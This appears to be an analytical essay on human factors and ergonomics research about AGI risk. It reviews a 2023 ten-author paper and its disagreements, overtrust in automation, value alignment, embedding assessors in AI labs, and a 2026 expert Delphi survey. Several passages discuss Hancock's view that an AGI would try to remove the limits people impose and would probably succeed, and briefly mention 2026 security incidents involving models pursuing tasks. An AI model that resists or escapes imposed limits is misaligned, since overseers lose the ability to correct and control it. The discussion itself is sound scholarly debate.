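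The field has mostly lacked comparisons between such analyses and the behaviour of real systems. In *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, Salmon complained in early 2025 that there had been little work on how AI technologies interact, or on the risks this creates in the wider system. One possible risk among interacting agents is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to somebody else.

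Broken-links analysis would probably miss a case where no agent checks the work, because every agent can have all the information it needs and still do nothing. An EAST model can record which agent is supposed to check, but an analyst would have to run the agents to find out whether any of them does.

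## The 2023 paper and the disagreements among its authors

Anyone who wants to run AI agents and observe how they divide work will probably need help from the people who build them. By 2023, Salmon saw little sign that ergonomists were getting that help. Salmon, Baber and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* that the 2021 paper had outlined possible uses for HFE, but that very little published work showed how the discipline could influence an AGI's design. Ten researchers, including Salmon, Carden and Hancock, discussed what ergonomists should do about this. They disagreed on many points, including whether AGI is possible.

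### Ten people, three questions

Each of the ten answered three questions in writing: what the main risks of AGI are, which HFE concepts matter most in developing and running an AGI, and how HFE can help make it safe, ethical and usable. The guideline was 500 words for all three answers, though nobody enforced it. They wrote independently, and Salmon collated the answers and added an introduction and a summary. Everyone then reviewed the whole text but could make only minor changes to their own answers, such as fixing typos.

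In 2021 three authors agreed on a verdict about a single imaginary machine. The 2023 paper has no test case, so it is no better evidence than the 2021 paper that the methods work, but it shows where ergonomists disagree.

The reasons for urgency had also changed since 2021, when the argument relied on forecasts. By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT was in wide use, and researchers who had tested an early version of GPT-4 thought it could reasonably be considered an early, incomplete AGI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. Salmon hoped the pause would give ergonomists time to join the discussion, but the developers continued their work.

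The recommendations changed the most. In 2021 Salmon, Carden and Hancock focused mainly on which methods could help and which needed extending. In 2023 the most common proposals were about access: working with AGI developers, taking part in projects from start to finish, and telling other disciplines what HFE can do.

In the abstract, Salmon and colleagues report "broad agreement" that AGI potentially poses an existential threat. Salmon's table of the answers lists such a threat for six of the ten. All six had already written about AGI with him, on either the 2021 paper or the McLean review. The three who had worked on neither (Catherine Burns, Nancy Cooke and Missy Cummings) named no existential threat. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the agreement may reflect whom Salmon usually works with more than what ergonomists in general believe.

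In his summary, Salmon also counts the answers as further support for the 2021 claim that all HFE concepts are relevant to AGI. This is generous, since only Salmon wrote that the "whole gamut" should apply, and he cited the 2021 paper for it. He was also the only one to mention physical ergonomics, in the form of control-room layout. The others mostly picked out a few concepts they considered important, and Gemma Read doubted that many of the traditional ones would survive.

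### Doubts about AGI itself

Cooke, who studies teams of people and machines at Arizona State University, rejects the premise. She thinks AI and people are intelligent in different ways, and that engineers can no more replicate people in an AGI than people can replicate a dog's sense of smell. She also doesn't see why anyone would want to, and would rather have narrow AI that complements human abilities or takes over work that is dull, dirty or dangerous. She thinks working dogs are a good model for AI, because a dog may be excellent at finding drugs or at finding bombs, but not both. If somebody did build an AGI, she would expect the same kind of risk as with guns, planes and social media, which people can use for good or evil.

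Cooke's argument against the possibility of AGI is an argument against copying the human mind, which the usual definition of AGI doesn't require. A machine can detect explosives without anything like a dog's nose. Her argument against wanting AGI is harder to answer, because it would hold even if AGI were easy to build. But somebody has to coordinate all those people and narrow systems, and she suggests using AI for that too. An AI that can direct a large mixed workforce might have to be fairly general.

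Cummings, a professor of robotics at George Mason University, worries less about AGI than about people who think it has already arrived. Tesla tells drivers to be ready to take over, but some have climbed into the back seat because the car seemed able to drive itself. Five good miles on a sunny day are enough to convince them. She expected somebody to die from following ChatGPT's medical advice because they had come to trust it after a sensible answer about a lotion for itching.

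Ergonomists had been collecting such cases for years. In a 2016 conference panel, *Matters of Ethics, Trust, and Potential Liability for Autonomous Systems*, Brill, Bliss and colleagues discussed a team that crossed the United States in under 59 hours with Tesla's autopilot engaged for 96 per cent of the time, in places at nearly 90 miles per hour. *The AI Danger In the Making*, a public statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the profession's American body, cites Cummings alongside research from 2026.

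Cummings also called ChatGPT "unquestionably" narrow and basically a statistical pattern-matching tool. That description is much less convincing now, but her warning about overtrust doesn't depend on it. As a system improves, people have more reason to rely on it and get less practice at catching its mistakes.

Burns, of the University of Waterloo, sees the danger in the users and in what the machine learns from them. An AGI would almost certainly learn from people, she writes, and it could pick up their racism as easily as their kindness. Her remedy is for humanity to become a species worth learning from, which is a reasonable goal but hard to plan a project around. More usefully, she advises ergonomics students to take courses in AI and machine learning, and researchers to publish where computer scientists will read them. The ten authors published their paper in the same ergonomics journal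 as the 2021 paper.

### Whether anyone can write human values down

Chris Baber, of the University of Birmingham, argues that alignment cannot solve the risks of AGI. Decision theorists represent values as utilities, numbers that measure how much somebody wants an outcome, and two parties are aligned when their actions contribute to the same utility. Baber thinks this misunderstands how people express values. If people write a utility function to counter the one an AGI is using, the AGI may adopt another, starting an arms race. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want by watching what they do, still assumes that people have clear and consistent values. Baber would prefer an AI that considers consequences case by case, through narrative and negotiation, and learns to appreciate how people experience them.

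McLean takes almost the opposite approach. An AGI that runs the roads has to balance safety, efficiency, the environment and other goals, and it might simplify the problem by dropping some of them. He suggests giving each goal a minimum and maximum priority, or developing algorithms for the trade-offs. That seems workable for traffic, where authorities already accept some delay for fewer deaths when they set speed limits. Baber's objection is stronger in a place like a care home, because whether a resident should go out alone, despite the risk of a fall, depends a great deal on who the resident is.

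Baber's conclusion still goes too far. An AGI that learned to care about consequences in the way he describes would be acting on human values, which most researchers would call alignment. He has criticised only one way of achieving it. Developers of language models already rely heavily on people's judgements of particular answers, which is a little closer to his case-by-case approach, although the training usually turns those judgements into numerical rewards.

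### Methods that may not keep up

Read, a colleague of Salmon's at the University of the Sunshine Coast, thinks many traditional HFE concepts could become redundant once superintelligent AGI is widespread. Ergonomists design displays and controls so that an operator can supervise a machine, but people probably couldn't supervise a superintelligent AGI directly, and it would probably design its own interfaces. Usability, workload and individual situation awareness would then matter less than what Read calls higher-level systems concepts. One of these is joint optimisation, the practice of designing social arrangements and technology together. For AGI, that would mean changing laws and government institutions as the technology changes, instead of fitting it into existing ones.

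This is a problem for the verdict of fifteen out of fifteen, because Prometheus becomes the kind of machine Read describes. The older concepts could still help before that happens. Read remains confident in the discipline as a whole and considers it uniquely placed to deal with AGI because it looks at whole systems.

McLean objects that most current methods describe a system at only one moment and are slow to apply, especially the systems methods. His own road study, for example, took a lot of work and covered only one version of MILTON. He wants to combine HFE methods with computer simulation, such as agent-based modelling, in which many simulated individuals follow rules and the analyst observes the resulting patterns. He also suspects that STAMP will fit future systems badly, because it arranges controllers in a hierarchy and those systems may look more like networks. Salmon, however,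 lists STAMP among the discipline's strengths.

Carden expects the path from narrow to general AI to be gradual, which would let analysts reassess the risks each time a system gains a new ability. They would check how the new ability interacts with everything around it, including anything that earlier abilities have already changed. For example, a hospital's AI might summarise patients' notes for a year and then start booking their operations. An analyst should ask whether staff still read the notes, because if they don't, a mistake in a summary can now affect an operation without anyone catching it.

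AI's progress so far fits Carden's view, but his plan works only if analysts can finish one assessment before the next ability arrives. It therefore depends on the faster methods McLean asks for. Carden seems to recognise this, since he also recommends agent-based modelling and using AI to handle the volume of analysis. With so much money behind AGI, eliminating the risks seems impossible to him, but he thinks reducing them is essential.

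Neville Stanton, of the University of Southampton, also favours small steps, with contingency plans and a way to reverse any change whose risks become unmanageable. He thinks the danger depends on how intelligent an AGI is and how much it is connected to. Marvin, the robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, may not be a problem because he is superintelligent but connected to nothing. Stanton's example of a dangerous AGI is Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films, which is both intelligent and highly connected.

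### Hancock's pessimism

Stanton's plan depends on people still being able to reverse a change when they want to. Hancock doubts that they can, and he also doubts that HFE will have much influence before then. This is surprising because he co-wrote the 2021 paper, which gave the discipline a crucial role. He had said much the same thing five years earlier, however, so his doubts did not begin after that paper.

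At the 2016 panel, Hancock distinguished automation from autonomy. Automation carries out largely fixed steps towards predefined outcomes, whereas an autonomous system learns from its circumstances and permanently changes what it can do, so its actions become harder to predict over time. He argued that designers had to set limits at once because such systems would evolve far faster than people, but said that designers would not do so, and blamed "the vacuity of the human species". He was milder in the 2017 journal article on the same theme, *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems*, where he was "not sanguine" about society's response and urged practitioners to put users' interests above the technical and financial motives for more autonomy.

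Hancock returned to the subject in *Avoiding adverse autonomous agent actions* (2022). Kieslich, a social scientist, replied to the article's online version in *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions* (2021). According to Kieslich, Hancock foresaw machines becoming truly independent agents, perhaps soon, with great promise and existential threats, and suggested measures to prepare for them. Kieslich added that public opinion would also affect what happened, through exaggerated expectations or excessive fears.

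Salmon published a commentary on the 2022 article too. He had already replied to an earlier Hancock article, on automated vehicles, with *The horse has bolted!* (Salmon, 2019), which called on HFE to catch up with the technology. In 2023 he repeated that the horse had bolted "in one sense", but said he was optimistic because more people were becoming aware of what HFE could do. Salmon and Hancock agree that the discipline is late but disagree about whether it can still catch up.

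Nothing in these texts shows Hancock withdrawing the 2021 argument. He didn't need to, because the three authors had argued that HFE *can* help to manage the risks, and he doubts whether anyone will allow it to do so.

His 2023 answers begin with what he calls the autonomy paradox. Companies promote AGI as a way to give people more autonomy, but human autonomy shrinks as the machines' autonomy grows. He means this as a general tendency, not a strict exchange. Google's experimental self-driving car, which came up at the 2016 panel, illustrates it well, although the example isn't his. The car had no steering wheel or pedals, so its passengers had free time during the trip but couldn't take over the driving.

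Hancock is less convincing when he attributes the risk to an AGI's "will to power". He gives no reason why an AGI would have one, and in the same set of answers he criticises people for projecting their own thoughts and values onto machines. The paradox can arise without a will to power, since people can give up control for convenience to a machine that doesn't seek it.

His second point is that companies adopt human-centred design when it helps profits and drop it as soon as it seems to threaten them. HFE's main alternative route is through professional design standards, which take years and would come too late for AGI. He therefore expects the discipline to be a "laudable, logical, but little-felt influence". He writes as an insider, and HFES's *Past President Pens "Are Humans Still Necessary?"* (2023) identifies him as a former head of the American society.

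Two critics of the field, de Winter and Eisma, also used Tesla as evidence, arguing in 2024 that the company had ignored decades of research on automation with no sign of a significant rise in fatal accidents. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025), a defence of the discipline, responds by citing safety recalls and documented deaths, and blames weak American regulation more than any failure by ergonomists. This answers the safety claim well but does little against Hancock, because a discipline that needs a strong regulator to make companies listen has the weakness he describes. The profession has at least discussed his doubts. Cooke and six others later held a debate, opinion polls and roundtables to follow up his question about whether humans are still necessary.

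Finally, Hancock expects an AGI to try to remove any limits people impose, and probably to succeed, perhaps in attoseconds. An attosecond is a billionth of a billionth of a second, and an ordinary processor needs roughly 300 million of them for a single step, so this is a figure of speech meaning that people would have no time to respond. If he is right, Stanton's reversals and Carden's reassessments work only until a system begins to resist them, and the limits have to be in place before then. The 2026 security incidents are weak evidence on this, because those models were pursuing a task rather than trying to get free.

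Salmon's tables show very little of this pessimism. They list "human-centered design" as the concept Hancock considers critical and "imposing limits on AGI" as the action he requires, but he expects companies to ignore human-centered design and an AGI to defeat the limits.

### A place inside the laboratory

Salmon wants human factors and ergonomics (HFE) to be part of AGI development now, from the earliest design work to daily operation. He admits that ergonomists won't achieve this by talking only to each other, and he feels that people in AI safety don't fully understand what the discipline can do.

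AI companies have since agreed to let some outsiders in. In October 2026, Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR that covers six staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Their staff publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

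All four are AI evaluation and research groups that assess the systems, whereas Salmon wants ergonomists to help design them. Public evidence of human factors specialists doing such safety work inside the leading laboratories is hard to find. The laboratories may well employ some people with the training, since technology companies often hire them to study how customers use a product, but Salmon has a much larger role in mind.

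Cummings's advice in 2023 seems the most practical, judging by the choice of assessors, since the companies presumably chose these four groups largely for their technical knowledge of AI models. She wanted a cohort of people equally skilled in AI and in human-systems engineering, and dismissed "performative and superficial" calls for human-centred AI. Burns warned that developers would otherwise find answers without ergonomists, as Anthropic did when it reworded its test instructions after the security incidents.

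Joining a development team would also make ergonomists partly responsible for what it builds. Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist on the 2016 panel, argued that a human factors engineer who helps design a system that might harm people shares accountability for its use, even if society has approved the technology. Salmon and colleagues urge HFE researchers to embed themselves in AGI programmes but do not discuss when they should refuse.

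### A larger panel

Salmon has since contributed to a much bigger survey of opinion, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. Salmon and McLean are among the many contributing authors, credited with investigation and with reviewing and editing the text. A core team of five others designed and led the study. Many of the contributing authors also served on the expert panel, so Salmon probably did too, but the answers are anonymous.

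The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's, and can then revise their own. This study had three rounds. The ten ergonomists had only one round in 2023, and because a rule barred substantial changes, Cooke never had to respond to Carden's gradual path, and McLean never had to respond to Baber's attack on utilities.

Some of the Delphi results bear on those disagreements. Competitive dynamics, a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. This risk is close to Hancock's worry about profit and speed. False information, which Cummings had feared from ChatGPT, was also in the top five. The experts on average put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics within five years at 16.6 per cent if nobody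 takes additional measures. "Catastrophic" covers more than a million deaths but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a far lower bar. The experts gave most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Hancock, however, expects the developers to put profit first and the standards to arrive too late.
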